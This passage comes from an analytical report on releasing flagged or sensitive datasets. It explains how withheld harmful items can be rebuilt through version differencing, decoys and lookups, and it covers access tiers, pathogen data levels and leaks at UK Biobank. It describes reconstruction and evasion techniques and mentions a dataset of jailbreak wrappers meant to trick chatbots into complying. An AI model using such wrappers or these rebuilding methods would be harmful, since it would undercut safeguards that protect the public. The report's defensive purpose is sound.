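Bloomfield and colleagues consider annotated data riskier than raw viral sequences, so their proposed Biosecurity Data Levels put it in higher tiers. Cells and organisms are so complex that it is hard to predict from a virus's genes alone how it will spread or how ill it will make people. A model trained on measured effects doesn't have to infer them from the genes. Measurements also take laboratory work, so people are less likely to find them elsewhere.

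The evidence against this view comes from models trained without annotations. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and multiply. They say their tiers would need revision if such models generalise well enough from large amounts of raw data. Maiwald and colleagues also trained their unfiltered protein models only on sequences, and the models' agreement with laboratory results on viruses rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest.

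Maiwald and colleagues also tested how far laboratory measurements can make up for missing sequences. They trained the largest filtered model further on measurements from a mix of viral and non-viral proteins. This closed 82% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on held-out viral proteins. Training on non-viral measurements alone closed 63%. But the unfiltered model also improved when trained on the same measurements, so the filtered model still performed worse.

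In this experiment, sequences and measurements each added something the other did not fully replace. A lab that publishes measurements for sequences already in public databases may therefore be supplying missing data. How much this adds for the most dangerous traits is still unknown, because the tests measured general protein properties, such as stability, rather than the ability to cause harm.

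## Withholding items, labels and whatever rebuilds them

An owner who thinks a flagged dataset is too risky to publish in full has four main options: remove the harmful items, keep the items but drop the labels, make the labels coarser, or publish only totals. All four are forms of suppression, and they fail if a reader can work out the missing part from what the owner has published, now or earlier.

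### What each option costs

| What the owner publishes | Outside auditor | Model trainer | Person who means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset without the harmful items | Can't see what the filter took out | Gets a filtered corpus, but loses pages the filter wrongly removed | Has to find the items elsewhere |
| All the items, no labels | Can label a sample, but can't see the owner's mistakes | Has to pay for filtering | Has the items, but has to search for them |
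| All the items, coarse labels | Can check errors between broad groups | Can filter, but only where the owner drew the lines | Gets a bigger and less precise set |
| Only totals for the labels | Can compare datasets, but can't check any single label | Learns roughly how much filtering to expect | Learns which datasets are worth searching |

Removing the items hinders auditors the most. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a public corpus of English web pages. Its makers had dropped every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words. The filtered corpus alone (365 million pages) could not show what this had removed, so the researchers compared it with a version without this filter (395 million pages). They sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual.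 Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter had also removed 42% of the pages that software classed as African American English, against 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English.

Model trainers lost 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens to the filter, probably because a long page is more likely to contain at least one listed word.

Auditors can partly make up for missing data by running a developer's filter themselves. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on new samples of web pages. One word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. Such a test shows how a filter tends to behave, but not what a particular developer removed with it, and it is becoming harder to run. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and concluded that most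 developers now disclose neither their filtering scripts nor the results.

Coarser labels are a compromise. As in the invented corpus, a reader with only a yes-or-no flag has to open far more documents for each find than one who can sort by score. The flag is still enough for a trainer who only wants to discard the flagged documents. Merging categories also makes harmful documents harder to find, because a tag such as "dangerous technical content" is much less useful for searching than the name of a particular weapon.

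Coarsening fails if the owner groups the same scores in two different ways. Suppose one release groups severity scores into 0–2 and 3–5, and a later one groups them into 0–3 and 4–5. Any document in the upper group of the first release and the lower group of the second must have a score of 3. Most national statistical agencies use one standard set of categories to limit this problem.

### Primary and secondary suppression

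Suppose an owner publishes the number of flagged pages in each category but hides the smallest figure:

| Category | Flagged pages |
|---|---|
| Insults | 60 |
| Sexual content | 37 |
| Weapons | hidden |
| Total | 100 |

If a table shows a total of 100 and two of its three parts, 60 and 37, anyone can work out that the hidden part is 3. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, describe the standard remedy of hiding the sensitive figure (primary suppression) and then hiding other figures so that nobody can calculate it (secondary suppression).

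If the owner also hides the 37, a reader learns only that the two hidden figures add up to 40, so the number for weapons could be anything from 0 to 40. If the second hidden figure were 1 instead of 37, the two would add up to 4, and the reader would already have a good estimate. The owner could hide the total instead, but *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the handbook, advises against this where possible because totals for large groups are usually what the public most needs.

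The number of extra figures that must be hidden rises quickly in larger tables. If a table also breaks the pages down by source and gives a total for every row and column, hiding one figure means hiding at least three others, because each affected row and column must have at least two figures hidden.

Totals can also reveal individual labels if the groups are too small. If an owner publishes the number of flagged pages on each website, the count for a one-page site is that page's label. A minimum group size helps, but a reader can still subtract the count for one group from the count for a slightly larger group that contains it. This is called differencing, and *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the handbook, warns that suppression does not protect against it.

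The Australian Bureau of Statistics developed the cell key method partly for this reason. Each record has a fixed random number. To publish a count, the agency adds up the random numbers for the records in that group and uses the part of the total after the decimal point to look up a small adjustment to the count, such as plus or minus 1. The same group always gets the same adjustment, so repeating a query doesn't help anyone average out the noise. Subtracting one count from another also no longer gives an exact answer.

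Updating a statistic after someone withdraws their data can expose people who did not withdraw. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median as an example. Suppose five people have scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the owner publishes the median, 30. If the person with 50 withdraws and the owner then publishes the lower of the two middle scores, 20, the update reveals another person's score. For one specially constructed task, the researchers prove that an adversary who controls a few records and deletes them one by one can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. Ordinary totals leak far less, but it still makes sense to update them rarely and in large batches.

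### How a withheld set comes back

Subtraction works on lists of documents as well as on numbers. If someone has the whole corpus and the cleaned corpus, the flagged set is whatever appears only in the first. An owner who withholds the flagged set therefore has to think about everything else that could rebuild it:

- **An old version and a new one.** C4 is a deliberate example, since both versions are public. The roughly 30 million pages that differ can have an enrichment factor of at most 13, because they make up 8% of the corpus.
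- **A removal list.** *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021) describes a collection of public tweets that its organisers kept up to date by removing anything users had deleted or made private. To help participants do the same, they supplied a file listing only the content to delete. That file protects users if everyone follows the rules, but it also picks out the tweets their authors no longer wanted people to see.
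- **A word list.** If the filter simply looks for listed words, anyone with the list and the original pages can repeat it exactly.
- **A released classifier.** The same is true of a classifier if the owner also publishes the score at which it rejects a page. Without that score, a person can still rank every page and start at the top.
- **Item numbers with gaps.** If a new release contains documents 1, 2 and 4, its owner has removed document 3. Someone with an older copy can look it up.

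Owners often create these routes for good reasons. *SURGE* (2026) sets out a careful policy for a dataset of social media posts. Each new version leaves out posts that users or platforms have removed, and a changelog gives the number of removal requests. But under the same policy, researchers who want to reproduce an earlier result should use the version from that time. As long as old versions stay available, anyone can compare two versions and find the removed posts.

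Renumbering the documents closes the last route but not the others, because a program can match documents by their text. It also makes it harder for researchers to refer to specific documents. Withholding the word list and the classifier is more effective, unless the owner has released an unfiltered version alongside the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem in their biology project by publishing only unfiltered corpora.

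The handbook advises agencies to explain their methods to the public but keep the exact settings secret, since an intruder could use them to undo the protection. A dataset owner could likewise describe the kind of filter and publish its error rates without releasing the word list. But withholding the list prevents auditors from rerunning the filter, and is hard to justify when the list contains only ordinary swear words that anyone could write down in an hour.

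### When other columns give the labels away

Dropping the label column may not be enough either, because other columns can contain the same information. *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024) describes 3.5 million pieces of evidence that American students used in debating competitions. The makers had shortened the students' names to two letters, but in May 2026 Hugging Face delisted the dataset because it still identified them. According to an appendix later added to the paper, one column held the original file names, which included the debaters' full surnames and their school.

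The makers removed 26 columns in two passes. In the second, they dropped fields that named nobody but could be used to look people up. A tournament and a round number are enough to find the debaters in public results, so they removed both. In a dataset of flagged web pages, columns for the reviewer, the processing queue or the reason for a delay could similarly reveal which pages are harmful, since those pages may go through a different process.

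They left the text unchanged and acknowledge that a person could still match it to the public website it came from. They argue that this now takes deliberate effort, whereas the old table had done the work for everyone: "The convenience was the harm". This applies the counterfactual test from earlier, and it is a fair defence for new users. But people who downloaded the 2024 version still have the 26 columns, and because the text is identical in both versions, they can match those columns to the new table.

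### The Re-LAION-5B removals

LAION had to deal with old copies on a much larger scale. If it had removed only the 2,236 links that matched known or suspected abuse material, anyone with an old copy of the index could have identified exactly those links by comparing it with the new one.

LAION removed far more links when it released its cleaned index, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The index has two versions, "research" and the stricter "research-safe". LAION encouraged people with data derived from the old index to compare it with the new one and delete any links missing there. It said this was safe because the illegal links were "safely buried" among a large number of irrelevant ones.

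| Version | Links removed | Share of the original | Removed links per match | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 65 million | 1.1% | 29,000 | About 90 |
| Research-safe | 176 million | 3.0% | 79,000 | About 33 |

Both sets of removed links contain all 2,236 matches, so recall is 100% and the enrichment factor is 1 divided by the share removed.

The cover helps a lot, because without it every link in the difference would be a match. As it is, someone opening links by hand would need to open about 29,000 for each match, and LAION thinks more than half of the matches no longer led anywhere. The comparison also adds fairly little for people who kept the old index, because the unsafe score in that index already had an enrichment factor of about 30, and the comparison's is at most about three times higher.

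There are still three problems with calling it safe. First, the stricter version removes more links, but this gives no extra protection, because anyone can use the other version and get the smaller set of removed links. Second, LAION made the research version by removing links with a high unsafe score and suspicious words in their captions, so abuse material that no organisation had yet listed is probably more common among the removed links than in the index as a whole. The figure of one in 29,000 counts only known material. Third, mixing the known links with many others can stop a person who opens them one at a time, but it is much less effective against software.

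The cover seems to protect the comparison well enough against casual browsing, but not against a determined person with automatic tools. LAION was probably still right to publish the cleaned index, because it gave many people a practical way to clean their own copies, and a determined person could already sort the old index by score.

LAION's figures also don't add up exactly. LAION (2023) put the original index at more than 5.85 billion entries, and the 2024 announcement gives the new total as 5,526,641,167. The difference is over 320 million, well above either removal figure. If all of those links had been removed, about one in 145,000 of them would be a match, and the enrichment factor would be about 18. But the extra losses help hide the matches only if nobody can tell them apart from the safety removals.

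The removed links also include other sensitive material. Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links to images that might expose private details about children. LAION could confirm only some of these but removed every one it found in the index.

There is weak but direct evidence that people want this kind of difference. In an undated Hugging Face post, *Can you release a list of all images that were filtered out*, jrtayloriv asked for the identification number of every image that LAION had filtered out, in order to "train custom models on the missing information". The post is about explicit images in general and gives no sign that the writer wanted anything illegal. One request is little evidence of how many people would use such a list, but it shows that somebody saw the removed items as a training set in their own right.

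Removing a link from a dataset has no effect on models already trained on the old index. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but also wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models".

### Decoy removals

LAION's extra removals acted as decoys, meaning items that an owner removes partly to hide which of the other removed items are harmful. In *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms*, Minaei, Mouli and colleagues (2020) tested deliberate decoys to protect people who delete embarrassing tweets, because deleting a tweet can draw attention to it. One French account collected and published deleted tweets, including some from ordinary users with fewer than a thousand followers.

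In their scheme, volunteers offer harmless posts, and the platform deletes some of these whenever other users delete damaging ones. The researchers simulated ten rounds with real tweets. In each round, an adversary paid people to label 200 deleted tweets and used the labels to train a classifier to spot the damaging ones. They measured success with the F-score, which combines precision and recall:

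- Without decoys, the adversary's F-score reached about 75%, compared with 48% for random guessing.
- One randomly chosen decoy for each damaging tweet lowered the score by only about 7 points.
- One decoy that a second model had chosen to look damaging lowered it to about 45%.

Adding more decoys helped less and less. Decoys also can't protect the most extreme posts, because no harmless post looks like them. This is a serious limit for a dataset of dangerous knowledge, since very few harmless pages resemble a complete set of instructions for a weapon, while ones that resemble a crude joke are easy to find.

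Decoys also cost good data, and the cost is easy to calculate. Suppose the owner of the invented corpus, with a million documents and 1,000 harmful ones, manages to remove every harmful document and adds decoys that nobody can tell apart from them:

| Decoys per harmful document | Documents removed | Harmless data lost | Precision of the difference | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |
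| 9 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10% | 100 |
| 99 | 100,000 | 9.9% | 1% | 10 |

To bring the enrichment factor down to 10, the owner has to discard a tenth of the corpus. The best decoys are harmless documents that look harmful, such as medical advice, news reports and legal debates, but losing these also does the most damage to the corpus. The C4 word list accidentally removed many pages like these, which made the corpus less useful for the communities that Dodge and colleagues were worried about.

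Decoys protect less with each new release if they are chosen afresh. Suppose the owner in the last row of the table draws 99,000 new decoys at random from the original corpus for each version. Any two versions will share only about 9,800 decoys. Someone who keeps only the documents missing from all of three versions gets the 1,000 harmful documents and about 970 harmless decoys. Precision rises from 1% with any single release to about 50% with all three.

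The owner can prevent this by removing the same decoys every time, much as the cell key method always makes the same adjustment. Newly discovered harmful documents then need their own decoys. If the owner removes only five more harmful documents from the second version, anyone who compares it with the first can find all five. Removing documents in batches hides them better for the same amount of lost data, but it leaves known harmful documents in circulation for longer. Waiting is rarely acceptable for illegal material or anything that puts a person in immediate danger.

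### The rebuild test

Before they publish, statistical agencies test whether anyone could use the published figures to recalculate the hidden ones. Daalmans and de Waal (2010) call this disclosure auditing in *An Improved Formulation of the Disclosure Auditing Problem for Secondary Cell Suppression*. A dataset owner can do something similar by asking a colleague to try to rebuild the flagged set.

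The colleague should not have worked on the labels. They get a fixed time, perhaps two days, and only what the public will have: the new release, every earlier version, the paper, the code, any published models and word lists, and the original sources if those are public. They try each of the routes above, check the remaining columns for anything that correlates with the labels, and hand over a list of item numbers or fingerprints.

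The owner can score the result by comparing the two lists by computer, so nobody needs to open a harmful document. If handling the real list would be risky, the owner can mark a random group of harmless documents and put them through the same removal process. This will reveal leaks through old versions, item numbers and columns, but not through word lists or classifiers, which respond to the content. To test those, the owner could choose a harmless topic and build a filter for it in the same way.

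Suppose the real flagged set has 10,000 documents and the colleague returns a list of 12,000, of which 9,000 are in the set. The colleague has recovered 90% of the set, and 75% of the list is correct, so the suppression has failed. If the cause is an old version that the owner still hosts, taking it down will help with future users but not with those who already have a copy.

The owner also needs a comparison, because some of that success might not depend on the release. A second colleague can try the same task on the unlabelled corpus with ordinary search tools and freely available classifiers. If they also recover 90%, the labels were easy to reproduce, and the owner may be withholding useful data for very little protection. If they recover only 20%, most of the first colleague's success came from the published material.

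A dataset test is less conclusive than a statistical audit. A statistical agency can calculate the range of values a hidden figure could have, but a colleague who fails to rebuild a flagged set may only have run out of time or ideas. The owner also has to repeat the test before every new version, even one that only fixes errors, because people can compare each release with earlier ones.

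## Tiered access and lookup without download

Suppression gives everyone the same reduced dataset, including the auditors who most need the missing part. With tiered access, an owner can give a full copy to a few people, a partial copy to others, and answers to single questions to everyone else. This works only if the owner can tell trustworthy applicants from the rest and the people who get more data do not pass it on.

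### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies often plan access with a framework called the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to 2003, when the UK Office for National Statistics was preparing to let academics analyse confidential records. For a labelled dataset, the five questions might look like this:

- **Safe projects:** is this a proper use of the labels? Testing a filter for errors is, but compiling a list of people with HIV is not.
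- **Safe people:** do the applicants have the skill to handle the data, and will they follow the rules?
- **Safe settings:** where will they keep the data, and would anyone notice a mistake or a bulk copy?
- **Safe data:** does the release contain more detail than the project needs, such as scores where a yes-or-no flag would do?
- **Safe outputs:** could anything that leaves the project, such as a table, a quoted example or a trained model, give the labels away?

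Green and Ritchie describe the five kinds of safety as scales, so strict control of one can make up for weak control of another. If anyone can download a dataset, the owner has no control over people or settings, and all the protection has to come from changing the data. In a secure facility, researchers can see much more detailed records because the owner controls everything else.

Some critics call the Five Safes framework a box-ticking exercise, and Green and Ritchie concede that it can become one. They mention a British government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", which is meaningless because the framework helps people think about access but sets no standard to meet. They leave AI modelling out of their discussion because it presents different challenges. For example, nobody can check a trained model by eye the way staff can check a table of results.

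### What each level of access stops

Owners of labelled datasets can choose from roughly five levels of access:

| Level | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through warning | People who would come across the content by accident | Anyone willing to click |
| Request form | People unwilling to leave a name or accept the terms | Anyone willing to lie |
| Vetted download | Most people without a real project | Careless or dishonest users who pass the checks |
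| Secure research environment | Most bulk copying and accidental sharing | Remembering what one reads, borrowed logins, exports that the checks miss |
| Lookup only | Browsing the list | Testing items one at a time |

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out vetting that gets stricter as a tool's risk rises. For low-risk tools, the developer checks the user's email address and affiliation. For riskier ones, the developer might also ask for government identification or look for publications, and for the riskiest, might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project.

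They also recommend looser checks for people who use a tool on the developer's server than for people who download it, because the developer can watch what happens there. By the same reasoning, a dataset owner who can't vet someone well enough to send them the labels may still be able to answer their questions.

In a secure research environment, researchers send their code to the data, and only checked results leave. OpenSAFELY, which English researchers use to analyse health records, works this way. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains it with the same five questions. An auditor could use such an environment to count a filter's errors in each dialect and remove only the counts, though the dataset's owner would still have to guard against differencing.

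Model developers get much less from a secure environment, because a trained model could carry out the labels or the harmful knowledge. The US health programme All of Us lets researchers build models in its online workbench but not take them away, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). A secure environment is also expensive, especially if it needs enough chips to train models. It can't stop people from remembering what they read, which matters a great deal if a single document is enough to do harm, but little if the dataset is dangerous only in bulk, such as training data for a harmful model.

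### Three labelled datasets and their gates

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used the lightest form of access control, a content warning that viewers must accept on Hugging Face before seeing the data. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, contains more than a million prompts for training chatbots to refuse harmful requests in dozens of languages and testing whether they do. They released all of it under a permissive licence, including the harmful prompts and the "jailbreak wrappers", texts meant to trick a model into complying.

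Stricter access controls would probably have achieved little. The researchers built the prompts from two public datasets and also released the software that produced them, so anyone with enough computing power could make a similar set. The dataset also pairs harmful requests with refusals, not harmful answers. Still, in the researchers' own tests, one small open model gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the wrapped prompts.

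Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, require more of applicants. Their dataset, ChiSafe-PAS, has 1,897 Chinese prompts about self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud and political satire. A native speaker wrote them to imitate the ways people disguise such requests online. Applicants fill in a form, agree to use the data only for research, and promise not to train a model to be more harmful. The researchers also withheld prompts for specific harmful procedures from the public release.

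This gate has more to protect, because Zaghouani and colleagues argue that language models are bad at inventing realistic disguises, which would make the set hard to reproduce. But the paper describes no check on who applicants are or whether they keep their promises. Withholding the procedural prompts is probably the stronger safeguard, because it does not depend on applicants' honesty.

*MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) makes its still images openly available but requires people to request the text files, which contain the labels, descriptions and transcripts. The dataset covers 19,422 YouTube videos that domain experts, GPT-4 Turbo and crowd workers classified as harmful or harmless, with six categories of harm, including clickbait, hate and physical harm. Anyone can see the dataset's record on the research archive Zenodo. According to the deposit page (*MetaHarm*, 2025), the image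 folders do not separate harmful videos from harmless ones.

Keeping the labels behind a request form hides less than it seems to, because at least two of the three kinds of labeller called 14,019 of the videos (72%) harmful. Even perfect labels could therefore have an enrichment factor of only about 1.4 within this set. The open images are already close to a flagged set, much like NudeNet. The form mainly protects the categories, which matter more because they separate videos about self-harm from videos with misleading titles.

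The licence may also weaken the access restrictions. Jo and Wojcieszak put the record under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone share copies as long as they credit the source. If the licence covers the restricted files, an approved applicant could lawfully post them online, although the paper forbids misuse. Dataset owners who restrict downloads should also restrict redistribution.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

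All three teams had to decide for themselves how strict to be. Bloomfield and colleagues want a common rule for data about pathogens, and their Biosecurity Data Levels match five kinds of data with five sets of controls. In simplified form:

| Level | Data | Access | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Access logs, rate limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
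| 2 | Functional data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users | Hardware security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| 3 | Functional data on traits such as transmissibility, for families likely to infect humans | Approved uses | Secure research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | Functional data on variants with worse traits than known natural strains, for families that could cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance | Secure research environment with fuller tracking and facial recognition |

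Functional annotation can move a viral sequence up several levels without changing the sequence itself. On its own, the sequence is at level 1. If a laboratory adds measurements showing how the sequence affects transmission between people, the record moves to level 3. If the measurements show that a variant spreads better than any known natural strain, the record moves to level 4.

The rules would cover only newly created data. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) points out that dangerous data can't be recalled once it is on the open web, and reports that more than 100 researchers support controls of this kind. Bloomfield and colleagues want most biological data to stay open, and they call their examples for each level preliminary.

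In the National Academies' view, nobody can identify in advance which data points would make a model dangerous, so the main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research. Maiwald and colleagues found partial evidence against this view, since filtering out viral data weakened their protein models almost only on viruses, but vaccine researchers need predictions about viruses too.

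*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a more practical objection. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

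Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far SARS-CoV-2 would spread, so an expert panel would have had to grant the exemption before it had clear evidence that one was needed. The genome would have been at level 1, where checks could be quick, but delays to the functional data could have slowed vaccine development.

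The restrictions could lift automatically when a new human outbreak is reported, and the panel could restore them later. That would remove the delay, but it would also release the data before anyone had weighed the risk, and nobody could take back copies already made.

### Checking a password without sending it

Lookup-only access avoids the need to decide who gets a copy, because nobody does. Have I Been Pwned, a website that the Australian security researcher Troy Hunt started in 2013, lets people check whether a password has appeared in a data breach. Since 2018 it has used a method that keeps the password private:

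1. The user's software turns the password into a hash, a fixed-length code that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. For the password "password", the 40-character hash starts with 5BAA6.
2. The software sends only those first five characters.
3. The server returns the remaining 35 characters of every hash on its list that starts with 5BAA6, along with how often each password has turned up in breaches.
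4. The software looks for the rest of its own hash in that reply.

Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16⁵, or 1,048,576, possible beginnings. The list had about 500 million passwords in 2018, an average of almost 480 for each beginning. The lookup doesn't reveal to the server which of them the user was checking, or whether there was a match.

This protects the person asking but not the list. Someone who requested every possible beginning at one a second would have the whole list in 12 days. Hunt doesn't mind, and he offers the list for download because websites use it to reject weak passwords.

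The owner of a flagged set cannot hide which documents it contains by publishing only their hashes if the documents come from a public corpus. Anyone can hash the whole corpus and see which documents match.

Have I Been Pwned takes more care with searches by email address. After hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, in 2015, Hunt decided to let only the verified owner of an address find out whether it appeared in the records. Otherwise, a spouse or employer could have checked on anyone. The ROOTS search tool lacks this safeguard. For labels on personal data, checking ownership is probably the most useful feature a lookup service can have.

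### Hash lists for abuse images

Child-protection organisations help companies block known abuse images by sending them lists of hashes instead of the images. A company calculates a hash for each picture a user uploads and compares it with the list. Ordinary hashes match only exact copies, so many companies use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

Neither kind of hash can recognise an image that nobody has reported before. In 2022 Shubham Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London showed that people can alter images to evade several perceptual hashing methods. Accepting looser matches would catch more altered copies but also flag more harmless pictures.

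Perceptual hashes can also reveal something about the original. In 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a model to reconstruct rough, blurry versions of ordinary test pictures from their hashes in PhotoDNA, a widely used system. The organisations therefore have good reason to share their lists only with vetted companies, or to do the matching themselves.

### Screening DNA orders against a hidden list

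Companies that make custom DNA check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Customers want to keep their designs secret, and the people who maintain the list of hazards may want to keep the list secret too, because publishing it would draw attention to the sequences that experts fear most. SecureDNA, a free screening system from an international group of biologists and cryptographers, is designed to protect both the designs and the list.

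The company's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a number, h. It then works with powers of h in a number system where they are extremely hard to reverse:

1. The software picks a random number r and sends hʳ to a group of key servers. Without r, the servers can't work out h.
2. The servers raise this to a secret power k and return hʳᵏ. Each server has only part of k, so no single one can do the calculation alone.
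3. The software removes r, which leaves hᵏ.
4. It sends hᵏ to a database that stores the hazards in the same form, and the database reports any match.

The company never sees the list or reveals the order to the database. Someone who stole the database could not find out which public sequences were on the list by running them through the same calculation, because they would not have k. A plain list of hashes does not have this protection.

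### What repeated queries reveal

Even with perfect encryption, a user learns from each answer whether one item is on the list. There are more than a billion billion possible DNA sequences of 30 letters, so nobody could recover SecureDNA's list by trying them all, but a user could still test particular sequences. The system therefore limits how much each customer can screen. In 2025 a team led by the computer scientist Alan Sherman found a weakness that could have let an attacker bypass those limits under certain conditions, and the developers fixed it.

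Documents in a public corpus are much easier to test, because there are far fewer of them. If the owner of the invented corpus of a million documents answered 1,000 queries a day for each account, checking every document would take almost three years with one account and 100 days with ten.

A person who already had a rough list would be much faster. The keyword search described earlier returned 20,000 documents, of which 500 were harmful. Looking them all up would take 20 days. If the labels are as accurate on these documents as on the rest of the corpus, they would flag about 400 of the harmful ones and 180 harmless ones, a precision of 69%, compared with 2.5% for the search alone and 8% for the labels alone. A lookup service can therefore be more revealing to someone who combines it with another source than the full list would be on its own.

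Lowering the limit to 100 queries a day would stretch those 20 days to 200. It would hardly affect someone checking their own name, but a developer who wanted to filter a million documents would have to wait 27 years. The owner could offer to filter the corpus for the developer instead, but then the developer could compare the filtered corpus with the original and see exactly what was removed.

Lookup therefore suits people who need a few answers, not developers who need to clean a whole corpus. Rate limits work only if each person has one account, so a lookup service for risky labels still needs some identity check. Carter and Butchello's interviewees add that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of queries can flag unusual users for review.

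### Lumen's database of takedown notices

Lumen, a project at Harvard University, collects requests to remove material from the internet, many of them copyright complaints sent to Google. Researchers use the collection to study abusive requests. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, for example, used it to find forged court orders that people had sent to get unflattering pages removed from search results.

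A copyright takedown notice has to include the location of the infringing copies, so a public archive of notices is also an index of pirated films and music. In 2014 the Copyright Alliance, an industry group, complained to the US Congress that the archive had become the largest repository of links to such copies on the internet.

In 2019 Lumen stopped showing full URLs to casual visitors. A public notice now lists each website and how many of its URLs the complaint names. To see the full URLs, a visitor gives an email address and receives a temporary link to that notice. Researchers can apply for wider access.

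The compromise works well for people who want to check one complaint, and makes it tedious to collect links in bulk. It doesn't hide which websites receive the most complaints, and anyone can create more email addresses. The change probably did little to reduce piracy, because people could already find the same films with an ordinary search. The design would be more useful for a list of items that are hard to find in other ways.

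### Do gates hold?

UK Biobank provides some of the best evidence on vetted access. It holds genetic, lifestyle and health data from 500,000 volunteers, and more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. Some of these researchers accidentally uploaded participants' data to the code-sharing site GitHub, and UK Biobank issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. One dataset posted online contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

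The researchers had meant to share only their code, as good scientific practice encourages, but included data by mistake. UK Biobank's chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, told participants that after 14 years there was no evidence of any of them "being unwillingly identified". That is somewhat reassuring, but anyone who identified a participant from the data would have little reason to report it.

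In April 2026, sellers offered UK Biobank data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. According to the oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026), one listing came from an approved project at a Chinese hospital. A postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale. UK Biobank believes nobody bought any of the data. It had checked the project and the colleague, but not the postgraduate.

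These figures allow a rough estimate for smaller datasets. Eighty notices for 22,000 researchers is about one for every 275. If each approved user independently had a 1 in 275 chance of posting the data online, the chance of at least one leak among n users would be:

1 − (1 − 1/275)ⁿ

That gives 17% for 50 users and 84% for 500. The true rate could be higher or lower, since some leaks go unnoticed and one careless researcher could cause several notices. Even so, an owner should count recipients as well as vet them, because a single public copy lets anyone bypass the gate.

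Copies of other restricted releases have spread too. The makers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ask people to register and accept research-only terms, but copies have long been available on a file-sharing site for academics. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone on 4chan had posted a link to a copy. LLaMA was a model and not a dataset, but access to it was restricted in the same way. Once a copy is public, such restrictions mostly burden people who follow the rules.

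These cases show that gated data can leak, but not how many people gates turn away, because nobody counts the would-be abusers who see a form and give up. An owner should therefore expect a gate to reduce casual misuse and delay wider copying, and should not release, even behind a gate, anything that would be intolerable if it became public.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the Xianyu listings that researchers need oversight while they use the data, not only approval at the start. UK Biobank plans to reopen access in phases, with fuller checks on researchers and their institutions, more active monitoring and tougher penalties, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

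### Who gets left out

Stricter checks make access harder for people who do not work at well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded organisations over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

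All of Us shows how this happens. It vets users instead of reviewing every project, which saves approved researchers a lot of time, but each user's institution has to sign a contract accepting responsibility for them. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed. A freelance auditor or a volunteer who maintains a dataset for a minority language may have no institution to sign for them, though they may be the first to notice that a filter is removing their community's speech.

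Bloomfield and colleagues report that US National Institutes of Health committees, which review requests for genetic data case by case, can take months to decide, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary or unexplained refusals that are hard to appeal. For pathogen data, they propose guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. The owner of a labelled dataset could do something similar on a smaller scale by publishing the criteria for access, answering requests within, say, two weeks, and having someone outside the project reconsider refusals.

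The UK Biobank cases also suggest that an applicant's affiliation is weak evidence that data will be kept safe, since the leaks came through approved projects at recognised institutions. Dataset owners could give less weight to where applicants work and more to what they need. For example, an independent auditor who wants to know how often a filter removes text in a particular dialect can send code for the owner to run and get back a table of error rates, without a university contract or a copy of the labels.

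## Synthetic and surrogate data

An owner who can't share real data may be able to share a substitute. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that statistical agencies could stop publishing people's real survey answers altogether. His method works roughly like this:

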